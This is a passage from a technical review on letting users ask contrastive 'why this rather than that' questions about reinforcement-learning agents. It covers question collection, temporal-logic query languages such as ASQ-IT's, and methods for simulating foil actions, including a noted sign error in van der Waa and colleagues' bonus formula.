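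Amitai and colleagues next taught participants a template to fill in using text boxes. It required a start and an end, and participants could add conditions for what happened in between. For example, "The frog crosses the river without turning back" became a start before the river, an end above it, and a ban on moving down. Participants' requests became better defined. The researchers then replaced the text boxes with drop-down menus to prevent typing errors, narrow the range of queries and reduce mental effort.

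The pilots also helped the researchers choose the words in the menus. In the driving task, people often asked about the car's lane and its position relative to other cars, so those became the main predicates. When 40 new people tried the finished menus and said what was missing, they mostly wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars. Some also wanted to see how the car reacted to emergency vehicles or obstacles on the road. These requests may not have come up in the pilots, or the researchers may have left them out to keep the menus simple.

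### Which part of a movement the user means

With a physical robot, even a fully specified foil may contain details the user doesn't care about. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues separate questions about why the robot failed to find a movement from questions about why it took one path rather than another. The second type may concern the whole movement, some of the joints, the position of one part such as the hand, or a quantity such as power use. It may also concern only a short stretch of the movement.

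In one of their examples, a hypothetical user wonders why a robot didn't approach a handle from the front. The question is mainly about the hand near the end of the movement, but their system requires the user to specify positions for the whole robot. The foil that the researchers entered for this user made the robot bump into an object behind it. They chose this foil to show how the system can suggest a nearby movement that works, but it also shows how someone can ask a sensible question about the hand and get an answer about a collision elsewhere.

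Brandão and colleagues worked out these question types themselves. The 29 experienced roboticists in their study rated prepared explanations and did not supply questions. The types are a useful checklist for coding real questions, but the study doesn't show how often people ask each one.

### Do the findings carry over to trained agents?

The evidence on planners and robots is most useful for reinforcement learning if people ask about behaviour in much the same way whatever produces it. Two studies give some reason to think they do. The students in Penney and colleagues' study generally believed a human player was an AI and asked their questions on that basis. In Wachowiak and colleagues' videos, people controlled some of the robots remotely and learned policies controlled others, and participants could only ask about what they saw.

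A plan is a finished list of actions, whereas a policy can produce a different run each time. "Why is this action in the plan?" therefore has one meaning, but someone who asks the frog "Why do you go down?" may mean this hop, this run or a habit across many runs. Questions about the order of tasks, or about one action rather than another in a given state, carry over easily from plans to policies. Questions about scheduled times make less sense for an agent that just picks its next move, though people may still ask why it took so long.

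Trained agents also do things that planners and professional players rarely do, such as the unexplained downward hops that Amitai and colleagues noticed, and these are likely to prompt contrastive questions. Of the researchers in this section, only Amitai and colleagues collected replies specifically about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they asked about interesting behaviours and missing menu options rather than foils. A better test would be to show people a planner and a trained agent doing the same task and compare the questions they ask. Until someone does this, designers should treat the question classes from planning as a starting point.

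### Do people ask the same things in real use?

Studies that require participants to ask questions collect some that people would never have bothered to ask, so their averages don't show that many users may ask almost nothing on their own. Wachowiak and colleagues required four questions per scenario. In the StarCraft study, where nobody had to ask anything, one pair asked 89 questions and two pairs asked only one each. One pair asked 13 of the 21 why-questions, and five of the ten pairs asked none.

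Even the StarCraft questions are an imperfect guide to real use. The students were talking to each other, and they might have asked different questions if they had been talking to a machine that could reply. They were also looking for key decisions because the researchers had told them to.

People's questions may also change as they get to know a system. Krarup and colleagues describe an automated drilling project in which users first asked general questions to check the planner's model. Once they trusted the model, they asked more about specific actions and alternatives. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise suspect that people start by asking what a robot can do and later ask why it departed from its usual behaviour. If so, a single session with newcomers will underestimate how often regular users ask contrastive questions.

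Prompted questions are good for finding out which kinds of question a language should express. To learn how often people ask each kind, designers need records of people using the system over time.

### A procedure for collecting questions

The steps below combine methods from these studies with fixes for their weaknesses. They are a proposal, not a tested protocol.

Participants should resemble the intended users and know the rules of the task but not how the agent works. If researchers don't explain the task first, many questions will be about the rules. Researchers should also record participants' experience, because it affects what they ask. In Wachowiak and colleagues' data, environment questions made up 9.8% of the questions from people with little robot experience and 3.1% of the questions from the rest.

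**What to show and say.** Use recordings of the actual agent, including ordinary runs and some with odd behaviour, and let people pause and rewind. Don't show them menus, templates or example questions. Begin by having them watch in pairs and talk, without asking for questions. Then replay the recording with the prompt "Stop whenever the agent does something you didn't expect. What would you ask it?" Write down their exact words before following up with these questions:

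1. What did you expect it to do instead?
2. When would that start and end?
3. If you said "too slow" or "too close", compared with what?
4. What kind of answer would satisfy you?

"Nothing in particular" is an acceptable reply to the first question, since some people are just curious. The last question comes from a suggestion by Wachowiak and colleagues, who sometimes couldn't tell what a participant wanted to know. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks.

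**How to code the replies.** Keep what the person said separate from what the researcher inferred. Here is how a made-up question about the frog might look:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "Why did it go back? There was a log right there." |
| Moment | Frog beside the river, 12 seconds in |
| Fact | Hops down |
| Foil | Jumps on the log |
| Source of the foil | Implied at first, confirmed in the follow-up |
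| Scope | This hop only |
| Unclear limit | How close "right there" is |
| Satisfying answer | Whether the frog could have reached the log |
| Predicates needed | Log ahead, log within reach |

Two people should code a sample of the questions independently and discuss their disagreements before one of them codes the rest. Wachowiak and colleagues' two coders agreed on 79% of 96 questions, and the researchers used the disagreements to improve their definitions. Questions that the planned system can't answer should stay in the data, because removing them would make coverage look better than it is.

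Researchers often stop collecting questions when new participants no longer add new kinds, but a small sample can easily miss a rare kind. If a kind makes up a share p of all questions, the chance that it doesn't appear among n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a kind that makes up 1% of questions, this chance is about 18% with 168 questions and about 5% with 300. At 11 questions per person, 300 questions require roughly 27 people. Questions from the same person tend to be alike, so getting the chance down to 5% probably takes more people than that.

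A reasonable rule is to collect at least 300 questions and continue until five people in a row add no new kind of question and no new predicate. Tracking the two separately is useful because people who tried Amitai and colleagues' menus found words such as "speed" missing even where the form of the query suited them. Researchers should then collect questions from another group and leave them unread until the language is ready for testing.

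## Designing a restricted query language

A restricted query language can be unable to express a question because it lacks a needed word or a suitable sentence form. Designers need to tell these cases apart, since adding words doesn't help when the sentence form is missing.

### Turning raw states into words

In the driving simulation that Amitai and colleagues used, a state is a table of numbers giving the speed and position of the agent's green car and of the cars closest to it. The pilot studies showed that people could not describe behaviour in these terms, so a domain expert wrote a short function for each predicate. The function for "lane 1" checks whether the green car's y position falls within a certain range. The function for "behind" compares the green car's x position with those of other cars in its lane. The expert writes each function once, and the computer applies it to every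 recorded state, turning each table into a short list such as "lane 1, behind".

For Frogger, the researchers also defined predicates for the agent's actions. "Action down" is true in any state where the policy picks down, so users can search for clips in which the frog never moves down or does so at least once. Contrastive questions need such predicates because the fact they ask about is often an action.

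Even a simple predicate contains design decisions that users can't see. As Amitai and colleagues describe it, "behind" has no distance limit of its own, so a user interested in tailgating may get clips in which the other car is far ahead in the same lane. The predicate also doesn't record which car is ahead. If a user asks for clips in which the agent stays behind another car while moving from lane 1 to lane 4, the agent may be following a different car in each lane.

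Designers can combine experts' knowledge of which conditions they can compute from a state with users' knowledge of what they notice. To do this, they can list the predicates that each collected question needs, then add the ones that make the most questions expressible. They should consider predicates in combination, because a question can be expressed only when the language has all the predicates it needs. For example, "Why did you speed up when the ambulance was close?" needs predicates for speed, ambulances and closeness.

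### When a user's word has no predicate

Some words that everybody understands are hard to define. Amitai and colleagues hope to support abstract descriptions in future, such as "risky". Suppose the green car is 20 metres behind another car and 5 metres per second faster. If neither changes speed, they will collide in four seconds. A designer could label every state with less than five seconds to a collision as risky. But this rule would not label a car as risky for following two metres behind another at the same speed, because the gap never closes.

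The designer could instead run rollouts from each state and call the state risky if more than 1% of them end in a crash. The label would then depend on how the agent drives, so the same gap could be risky for one agent and not for another.

Neither definition will suit everyone, so the system should show users which one it applies. It could offer "less than five seconds from a collision" and let the user change the number. If it has no suitable definition for a word, it should tell the user. The worst response is to substitute the nearest predicate without telling the user, who then gets a plausible answer to a different question and can't tell that this has happened.

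The table below lists the unmet requests from the two user studies of Amitai and colleagues' system, ASQ-IT. It adds what was missing in each case, inferred from how the system works.

| What users asked for | What was missing |
|---|---|
| The car's speed and its distance from other cars | Predicates, though the simulation already records the numbers |
| The positions of other cars | Predicates about those cars, and a way to refer to a particular one |
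| Cars that accelerate or brake near the agent | Predicates that compare successive states |
| Obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles | Probably the scenes themselves, as well as predicates for them |
| A condition partway through the clip, or several constraints at once | A sentence form |
| Lanes or positions to exclude ("not in") | A menu option, since the underlying logic has "not" |
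| The length of the clip | A search setting |
| Two queries side by side | A display |

Amitai and colleagues describe requests to see the agent in critical situations as complex or impossible to represent in the logic behind the menus. That may be true of some requests, but a predicate such as "faster than the car ahead" would work the same way as "behind". A designer who attributes every gap to the logic could spend months extending it when users only needed two more menu entries. However, participants generally preferred fewer options, so each new entry also has a drawback.

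### Describing how conditions follow one another

A predicate describes a single moment, so users need something more to describe a manoeuvre. ASQ-IT translates their menu choices into *linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf), a temporal logic for recordings that have an end. It has four main operators:

- "Next" (X) requires a condition to hold in the following frame.
- "Eventually" (F) requires it to hold in the current frame or at least one later frame.
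- "Always" (G) requires it to hold in the current frame and every later one.
- "A until B" (U) requires B to occur, and A to hold in every frame before it does.

Amitai and colleagues illustrate these with two clips of three frames each.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clip A** | Lane 1 | Lane 1 | Another lane |
| **Clip B** | Lane 1 | Lane 1 | Lane 1, behind another car |

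| Query | In words | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X lane-1 | In lane 1 in the second frame | Yes | Yes |
| F behind | Behind another car at some point | No | Yes |
| G lane-1 | In lane 1 throughout | No | Yes |
| lane-1 U behind | In lane 1 until behind another car | No | Yes |
| G ¬behind | Never behind another car | Yes | No |

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". Users of the full logic can also nest operators. For example, "lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1)" describes a zigzag from lane 1 to lane 4 and back.

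A computer applies these definitions without error, but people sometimes misapply them. The paper by Amitai and colleagues swaps the two verdicts for "always lane 1". This is presumably a slip, but studies of people who use temporal logic suggest that it is easy to make.

### How well people read and write temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people on a closely related logic for recordings that never end. They became interested after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They gave short translation tasks to students from two offerings of a university logic course and to 29 researchers who had used the logic before.

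| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an English sentence into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Turn a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and users have to write one to ask a question. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". For example, a formula for "whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state" needs an "always" at the front, or it constrains only the first moment of the recording.

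Ordinary English words also misled people. Half of the 2021 students, and 9 of the 11 in 2022, showed signs of believing that "red until green" is true even if the green light never comes on. Someone with this belief who searches for clips where the car is "in lane 1 until behind another car" would expect the results to include clips with no other car, but the search would leave them out. In the language the 2021 students learned, "after" took a single condition and meant "in the next state", but some students wrote "A after B", as they would in English. Greenman and colleagues later replaced the word with "next_state", and their data suggest that this helped.

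Another task was to express that the red light is on in exactly one state. Several people, including some of the researchers, wrote a formula meaning "eventually the light is red, and after that it is never red again". This formula also allows the light to flash on and off many times before it goes out for good. They seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. Greenman and colleagues suggest that designers consider adding an operator with that meaning, which a query language for non-experts could call "the first time that".

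Replacing the symbols with English may not be enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) studied signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for one team's plans. Participants had to judge whether every plan that followed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with a third of the time for guessing among the three answers.

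The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were also biased towards accepting the rules as valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan instead of checking whether any plan could lose. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

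People may do better with a simple query language than these results suggest, because checking every possible plan is much harder than describing one clip. Still, the results show that a designer can't assume people will understand a query just because it looks like English. Researchers often make a similar assumption. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

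### Fixed patterns instead of a whole logic

Engineers who check software have a long-standing way around this problem. Experts collect the kinds of statements people commonly need and write each one as a *specification pattern*, a formula with blanks. The engineer picks a pattern and fills in the blanks. For example, the "response" pattern states that one event must always lead to another. The engineer can also limit the pattern to part of the program's run, such as the time between two other events.

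A restricted query language can save users a lot of work. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. Writing this requirement as a temporal logic formula takes five "until" operators, each nested inside the one before.

A survey of 555 specifications from at least 35 sources found that 511 of them (92%) fitted a catalogue of eight patterns. Three patterns covered about 80%: something must always lead to something else, something must hold throughout, and something must never happen. This suggests that a short list of sentence forms can cover most of what people want to specify.

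The 92% is somewhat generous, though, because it includes 49 specifications that fitted only new variants of the patterns, which Dwyer and colleagues discovered during the survey. Without these, the share is 83%. The specifications also came from researchers and students who knew formal methods, and the survey did not test whether patterns make specifications easier to write or more accurate. Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require experiments with people.

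The catalogue also seems to have changed what people wrote. Of the 304 specifications by Dwyer's own group, including collaborators and students, 139 were written after the patterns existed, and all of these fitted the patterns. They were also more varied, with a third applying to only part of a run, compared with 5% of the earlier ones. The patterns may have helped people express things they would otherwise have left out, or people may have stopped writing things that didn't fit. Either way, this is another reason to collect people's questions before showing them any menus.

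### The pattern behind ASQ-IT

Verification patterns specify what a system must do, but ASQ-IT's users want to find examples of its behavior, so Amitai and colleagues designed their own pattern. It has a start, an end and an optional constraint on what happens in between. Blank slots don't restrict the search, so an empty query matches any clip. In the table below, c and d stand for conditions the user chooses.

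| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| c stays constant | (start ∧ c) ∧ X(c U end) |
| c changes | (start ∧ c) ∧ F¬c ∧ FG end |
| c changes into d | (start ∧ c ∧ ¬d) ∧ F(¬c ∧ d) ∧ FG end |

Suppose the start is "lane 1", the end is "lane 4" and c is "behind". With "stays constant", the agent must start in lane 1 behind another car and stay behind some car until it reaches lane 4. With "changes", the agent must start behind a car and get clear of it at some point. "FG end" means that the end condition holds from some frame onwards, which in a finite clip means that it holds in the last frame.

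The menu hides some fine distinctions. Under the usual definition of "until", a clip would still count as "stays constant" if the car got clear of traffic in the same frame it reached lane 4. Amitai and colleagues print a stricter definition, which requires the car to be behind another car in that frame too. This works for "behind", but users couldn't use it to ask for clips where the car stays in lane 1 until it is in lane 4.

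In a 2023 version of the paper, Amitai and colleagues give different formulas for the two kinds of change. These formulas let a clip continue after it meets the end condition. The search stops as soon as it completes a match, so both versions of the formulas should find the same clips, but they would give different results when checking a whole clip.

Combining 5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 sets of constraints gives 30,000 possible highway queries. Some of these contradict themselves, such as one that starts in lane 1 but stays in lane 2 throughout. None can include speed, which users often wanted to ask about. The number of possible queries is therefore a poor measure of how well the language covers users' questions.

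### Searching the stored clips

ASQ-IT builds its library in advance by running the agent in the simulator and storing each run with the predicates that are true in each frame. When a user submits a query, the system turns the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads a run frame by frame and tracks how much of the query the run has matched.

For example, a user could query a six-frame run for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 3, with no other constraint.

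| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The automaton reads forwards until it has matched lane 1 and then lane 3. This happens at frame 5, which becomes the end of the clip. To find the start, the system reverses the automaton and reads backwards from frame 5 until it reaches a frame in lane 1. That is frame 3, so the user sees frames 3 to 5. The search then resumes at frame 6. Since the system reads each frame at most once in each direction, the search time grows in proportion to the length of the run.

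Reading backwards finds the latest possible start, so the clip leaves out frame 2, even though the car was already in lane 1. The clip still shows the lane change, but a user can't tell from it how long the car waited before changing lanes. The system could also show a few seconds from before the match. Amitai and colleagues added limits on clip length to address a different problem. Some long clips matched the start and end but contained so much other behaviour that they didn't reflect what the user meant.

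For ten queries of varying complexity, building the automaton took 1.16 seconds on average, searching took 0.19 seconds and making the video took 0.39 seconds. Because the menus allow a fixed set of queries, designers could build the automata in advance. At this speed, building them for all 30,000 highway queries would take just under ten hours. Frogger's almost 11 billion queries would take about 400 years, so there the system has to build each automaton on request, which still keeps the user's wait under two seconds on average.

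### From finding clips to asking about a foil

ASQ-IT can only show what the agent has done, so it cannot show a foil that the agent never performs. One participant in the debugging study set up a difficult manoeuvre to see whether the agent would fail, and the experimenter had to explain that the system would never show this.

If a query finds nothing, the policy may never behave that way, the environment may not permit it, or the library may be too small to contain an example. In the small grid, a search for runs that begin with a step to the right finds nothing. The user learns that the library contains no such run, but not where going right would lead. To show that, the system needs to identify the foil in the question and simulate it.

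The following untested grammar, invented for the small grid, illustrates how a language could do this. Every question has the form "When you are [context], why do you [fact] rather than [foil] [duration]?"

| Slot | What the user can choose |
|---|---|
| Context | "In the left column", "in the top row" and "in the bottom row", alone or joined by "and", with or without "not" |
| Fact | Go up, go down, go left, go right or stay put |
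| Foil | Any of the same actions except the fact |
| Duration | For one, two or three steps, or until you can go no further |

The system first finds a state that fits the context and checks that the agent really does what the user named as the fact. If it doesn't, the system reports this instead of explaining something that never happened. Otherwise, it simulates the foil for the chosen duration, lets the agent's policy take over again and compares the two returns. Here are three questions in this language:

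1. "When you are in the left column and in the bottom row, why do you go up rather than go right for one step?"
2. "When you are in the left column and in the bottom row, why do you go up rather than go right until you can go no further?"
3. "When you are in the left column and in the top row, why do you go right rather than stay put for three steps?"

Questions 1 and 2 separate the two meanings of "Why not right?", the single step and the route into the trap. Without a duration slot in the language, users could not choose between them. For question 3, the system would report that going right returns 8.1, while staying put for three steps delays the goal and returns about 5.9.

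The context can also be too vague. For example, "in the top row" covers several cells with different returns. The system could ask the user to choose one cell or let them point to a moment in a recording.

The grammar can't express "Why do you go up and then right rather than right and then up?" because the fact and the foil are both sequences, and each slot accepts only one action. This is a serious gap, since van der Waa and colleagues' imagined user asks essentially this question.

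Adding "then" to the foil slot would partly fix this, but would make the language much larger. Each of the three predicates in the context can be required, excluded or left out, which gives 27 contexts. With 20 pairs of fact and foil and 4 durations, the language without "then" has 2,160 questions, a few of them meaningless. Letting users add a second, different action to the foil, with its own duration, would raise the total to 36,720. The language still couldn't express a different order of tasks, which Boggess and colleagues' queries can. A designer should check how many of the collected questions need "then" before adding an option that every user has to read.

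### Menus, fill-in sentences and typed formulas

The same grammar can have different interfaces. Menus are the most restrictive, but they can work well for "why didn't" questions. Ko and Myers's *Designing the Whyline* (2004) describes a debugging tool that lets programmers ask why something did or didn't happen when their program ran. Their *Debugging Reinvented* describes a later version that creates its list of questions from the program's code and a recording of its run. Developers pick a question about something the program displayed or failed to display, and the tool looks for possible explanations.

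Ko reports in *Debugging by Asking Questions About Program Output* that the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight. That figure comes from one of the tool's creators and concerns people fixing programs, so we can't assume that non-experts would gain as much from similar menus for a learning agent. A tool can also trace why something didn't happen in a program, because the code contains the conditions for it. A neural network has no such readable conditions, so an agent's designers would usually have to simulate the foil.

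Designers could copy how the Whyline generates its menus. A system for agents could offer the actions that the environment allows in the chosen state and the objects on screen. Users would then see a short, relevant list instead of every word in the vocabulary. The list should also include actions that the environment blocks, since "there is a wall" may be the answer the user needs.

The Whyline's answers are also a useful model. An online review, Brian's *Ko AJ, Myers BA (2004). Designing the Whyline*, lists three kinds of answer: the event happened without the programmer noticing, it always or never happens, or a chain of actions led to it. A system for agents should be able to correct a mistaken assumption in the same way. If someone asks why the frog didn't jump on the log, but it did, the best answer is a clip of the jump.

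Menus show people what they can ask, but they also encourage people to change their questions to fit the options. A log of valid queries may therefore leave out many questions that people gave up on. A "none of these" button with a text box would record at least some of them.

Fill-in sentences let users read the whole question back before they submit it. This is especially useful for contrastive questions, where users can easily swap the fact and the foil or overlook how long the foil lasts. However, natural-sounding words such as "until" and "after" can make users overconfident that they understand the query.

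Typed formulas give users the most freedom. ASQ-IT's search can already process any LTLf formula, so adding a text box for experts would take little effort. But the error rates that Greenman and colleagues found make typed formulas a poor choice for everyone else. Even researchers experienced in temporal logic may need help understanding what a formula means.

Examples can provide that help. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, in which users write a formula, check its meaning using features such as generated examples, and revise it if it doesn't match what they intended. The researchers found the tool useful in their own work even though they had a background in logic. Siu and colleagues also recommend testing displays that pair specifications with example runs.

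For non-experts, a sensible starting point is a fill-in sentence with a menu in each slot, shown beside two short animations, one of behaviour that fits the query and one of a near miss. For "stays behind another car until lane 4", the near miss could show the agent losing the car in front just before reaching lane 4. For a foil, the system could animate the proposed actions in the simulator before calculating an answer, so users could correct the duration first. None of the studies here compares menus, sentences and formulas for contrastive questions, so designers would need to test this arrangement with their own users.

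### Choices and warning signs

A query language can fail without producing error messages, because users may submit valid queries that don't mean what they intended. Designers can look for the signs below in pilot sessions and logs.

| Choice | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|
| Which predicates to include | Different people type the same word into the "none of these" box |
| Where to set a threshold, such as how near counts as "close" | People watch a clip that matches and say that the word doesn't apply |
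| Which sentence forms to allow | Users split one question into several queries and try to combine the answers themselves |
| Which words to use for time | People who can read the query aloud can't tell a matching clip from a near miss |
| What a blank slot means | Users are surprised by how varied the results are |
| How long a foil lasts by default | Users watch the simulated foil and say, "That's not what I meant" |
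| Whether to search recordings or simulate | Queries often return nothing, and users can't tell whether the behaviour is impossible or just missing from the library |
| How many options to show | Most users leave the same slots blank, or give up before they submit anything |

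## Answering "why not this action or strategy?"

Once a question specifies a state, a fact and a foil, the system can simulate the foil. The result depends on details that users rarely think to mention, such as how long the foil lasts and what the agent does afterwards.

### Forcing one action

The simplest method forces the agent to take the foil action for one step, then lets its policy choose every later action. It needs a simulator that can save the state the user asked about and restore it for the second run. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure and also lets users propose a sequence of actions.

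At the start of the small grid, this gives the familiar returns of 6.56 for going up and 5.31 for going right, and it also shows the agent stepping straight back after the forced move. Looking up the agent's action values alone could give the same two figures, but it wouldn't show the step back. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) points out that, in general, nobody can tell from a value estimate alone which course of events an agent expects. A value of 5 could mean a certain reward of 5 or an even chance of 10 or nothing, and most users would want to know which.

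When chance affects the outcome, one run of each alternative is not a fair comparison. Suppose a user asks why the green car stayed in its lane rather than overtaking, and the overtaking run ends in a crash that has little to do with overtaking, because another car happened to swerve only in that run. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two runs can both look plausible but fail to isolate the effect of a decision, because hidden background factors differ between them. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) address this problem in training agents by comparing what happened with what would have happened under the same randomness, which separates the effect of an action from luck.

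An explanation system can borrow this idea by using the same random numbers in both runs, so that the other cars make the same random choices. Comparing the runs then shows the user what would have happened on this occasion. If the user wants to know whether overtaking is generally a bad idea in such a situation, the system should average over many pairs of runs, with new random numbers for each pair.

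### What happens after the first step

Suppose the agent is in the top row of the grid, just left of the goal, and the user asks why it goes right rather than down. Going right earns 10 immediately. The agent's usual route never passes through the cell below, so suppose also that training left it with a bad policy there, which is to stay put. The system could simulate the foil in three ways.

| Simulated foil | What happens | Return |
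|---|---|---|
| Down once, then the agent's current policy | The agent stays put for the rest of the run | 0 |
| Down once, then the best available route | The agent reaches the goal two moves late | 8.1 |
| Down for two steps | The agent enters the trap | −9 |

The foil has the lower return in all three cases, but the user would learn something different from each. The return is 0 because the agent never learned what to do in the lower cell, though a user could take it to mean that the goal can't be reached from there. The 8.1 is the best return the proposal could achieve, and to find it the system has to plan or train again from that cell. The −9 is relevant only to a user who meant the agent to keep going down. If the user had a short detour in mind, an explanation about the trap addresses a weaker proposal than theirs.

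A single forced step can also change too little. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a system that shows people the outcomes of two alternative actions. When they first tried it in states where the agent's action values differed most, the driving agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two runs looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, though they note that in some domains a single deviation can't be undone. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets the alternative action continue over a time interval that the question specifies.

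A query language therefore has to specify both how long the foil lasts and what follows it, or ask the user. The grammar in the previous section has a slot for the duration but always returns the agent to its current policy afterward. A designer could add a choice between "then carry on as usual" and "then take the best route from there". If users ignore this choice in pilot sessions, the system can use a default and state it in the answer, as in "If I had gone down once and then carried on as usual, I would have got stuck."

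### Turning a strategy into a foil policy

"Right until you hit a wall, then up" is harder to force, because the number of steps depends on where the wall is. For questions like this, van der Waa and colleagues build a foil policy, simulate it alongside the agent's own policy, and report how the consequences differ.

The method first needs a vocabulary, so Van der Waa and colleagues propose training classifiers to recognise concepts in the raw state, such as a wall to the agent's right or a forest next to it. A second set of models predicts the outcomes of actions, such as landing in a trap or reaching the goal, and the designers mark each outcome as good or bad. The agent still learns from the raw states and rewards, so the vocabulary doesn't affect its behaviour.

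The user's strategy then becomes a set of bonuses. Going right earns a bonus until the classifier detects a wall on the right, after which going up earns it instead. By simulating these bonuses, the system learns a second set of action values, Q_I, which represents the user's preference. It adds them to the agent's own values, Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The foil policy chooses actions from Q_f in the same way that the agent chooses from Q_t. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the agent to take the user's proposed actions because the agent can still do something else where that brings more reward in the long run. However, the simulated foil may differ from what the user described, and the system should point out where it does.

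### A sign error in the printed formula

Each bonus has to be large enough for the user's action to overtake the agent's. Van der Waa and colleagues print this formula for it:

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) × w(sᵢ, sₜ) × [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, aₜ)] × (1 + ε)

Here a_f is the user's action, aₜ is the agent's action and R is the reward. The number ε is positive and sets how clearly the user's action should win. The agent's discount factor is λ, and λ_f is a separate one for the user's preference. The weight w shrinks as the simulated state sᵢ gets farther from sₜ, the state the user asked about:

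w(sᵢ, sₜ) = exp(−(d / σ)²)

Here, d is the distance between the two states and σ is a width the designer chooses. The weight makes the foil policy follow the user's strategy at first and then gradually return to the agent's own.

The difference in square brackets seems to be reversed. If the foil earns less than the agent's action, the bracket is negative, so the "bonus" makes the foil even less attractive. The stated purpose requires the agent's reward minus the foil's.

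Swapping the two terms is not always enough. At the start of the small grid, going up and going right both earn an immediate reward of 0, so the difference is zero in either order. The two actions differ only in their action values, which include later rewards, so the bonus should be based on Q_t(s, aₜ) − Q_t(s, a_f).

The ratio λ_f / λ causes another problem. According to the paper, setting λ_f to 0 makes the agent stick to the user's action near the starting state, but in the printed formula it makes every bonus zero. These may just be slips in the write-up, but it is safer to implement the method from its description than from the formula.

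### A worked example

Suppose the agent values going up at 5.0 and going right at 4.2, and the user asks, "Why up rather than right?" For simplicity, this example leaves out the discount ratio, sets ε to 0.1 and adds the corrected bonus directly to the value of going right. The bonus is (5.0 − 4.2) × 1.1 = 0.88. This raises the value of going right to 5.08, so the foil policy goes right. With the printed sign, the value would fall to 3.32 and the foil policy would go up, as the agent does.

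The next table shows how the bonus fades with distance if the agent's two values are the same in every state.

| Distance from the starting state | Weight | Bonus | Right, with bonus | Up | Foil policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 5.08 | 5.0 | Right |
| 0.25σ | 0.94 | 0.83 | 5.03 | 5.0 | Right |
| 0.5σ | 0.78 | 0.69 | 4.89 | 5.0 | Up |
| 1σ | 0.37 | 0.32 | 4.52 | 5.0 | Up |

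The agent switches back to going up well before a distance of one width, where the bonus has fallen to 0.32. It goes right only while the bonus exceeds 0.8, which means while d is less than σ√ln(1 + ε), or about 0.31σ. For the foil to last three cells, σ would have to be almost ten cells. Van der Waa and colleagues describe σ as setting how long the foil lasts and ε as setting how strongly the agent prefers it, but in this example both affect the duration. In the full method, bonuses from later steps can add up and make the foil last longer. The user can't see these numbers, so the designer should simulate the foil and check how many steps it lasts.

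Let σ be one cell, so that the foil policy goes right once and then up. The system simulates both policies from the same state for a fixed number of steps, which van der Waa and colleagues recommend should cover at least three widths. The classifiers then turn each run into concepts and outcomes. Suppose they produce these lists:

| Policy | What the run contains |
|---|---|
| The agent's | Next to a wall, at the goal |
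| The foil | Next to a wall, next to a trap, in the forest, at the goal |

The basic contrast in the paper is whatever appears in the agent's run but not in the foil's. In this example that leaves nothing, because the agent's policy is better only in what it avoids. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer the *symmetric difference*, which contains everything that appears in exactly one of the two runs. Here it consists of the trap and the forest, and the user would read:

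"If I had gone right for one step and then carried on as usual, I would have passed a trap and gone through the forest. Going up first avoids both."

The phrase "for one step" matters, because someone who had the whole bottom row in mind can see that the system tested something else.

Comparing lists can also miss the reason entirely. In the small grid, stepping right and back adds two moves. But both runs visit the left column, the bottom row and the top row, and both reach the goal, so their lists are identical. The system should therefore also compare the number of steps.

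When moves have uncertain results, van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating the most likely result of each one, but this can also hide rare dangers. If an agent has a 10% chance of slipping into a trap on each of five moves, the most likely run contains no slip, although the chance of at least one is 41%. They mention building a full probability model of the possible runs as an alternative. Averaging many random rollouts would also reveal the danger.

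Van der Waa and colleagues left tests on complex problems to future work. Their survey participants read prepared examples and tended to prefer explanations of strategies to explanations of single actions.

### Foils that lead to unfamiliar places

All of these methods need to predict what follows an action the agent normally avoids. A hand-built simulator such as the grid can do this reliably because its rules apply everywhere, but a learned model of the environment has the least data about the actions users ask about.

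*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) calls this the *action-coverage gap*. Developers typically train these models on recordings in which a human driver, for example, chose the actions, so the models' predictions are unvalidated for anything the driver rarely did. If no driver in the recordings braked hard on a bend, a convincing video from the model of the car doing so is weak evidence of what would happen.

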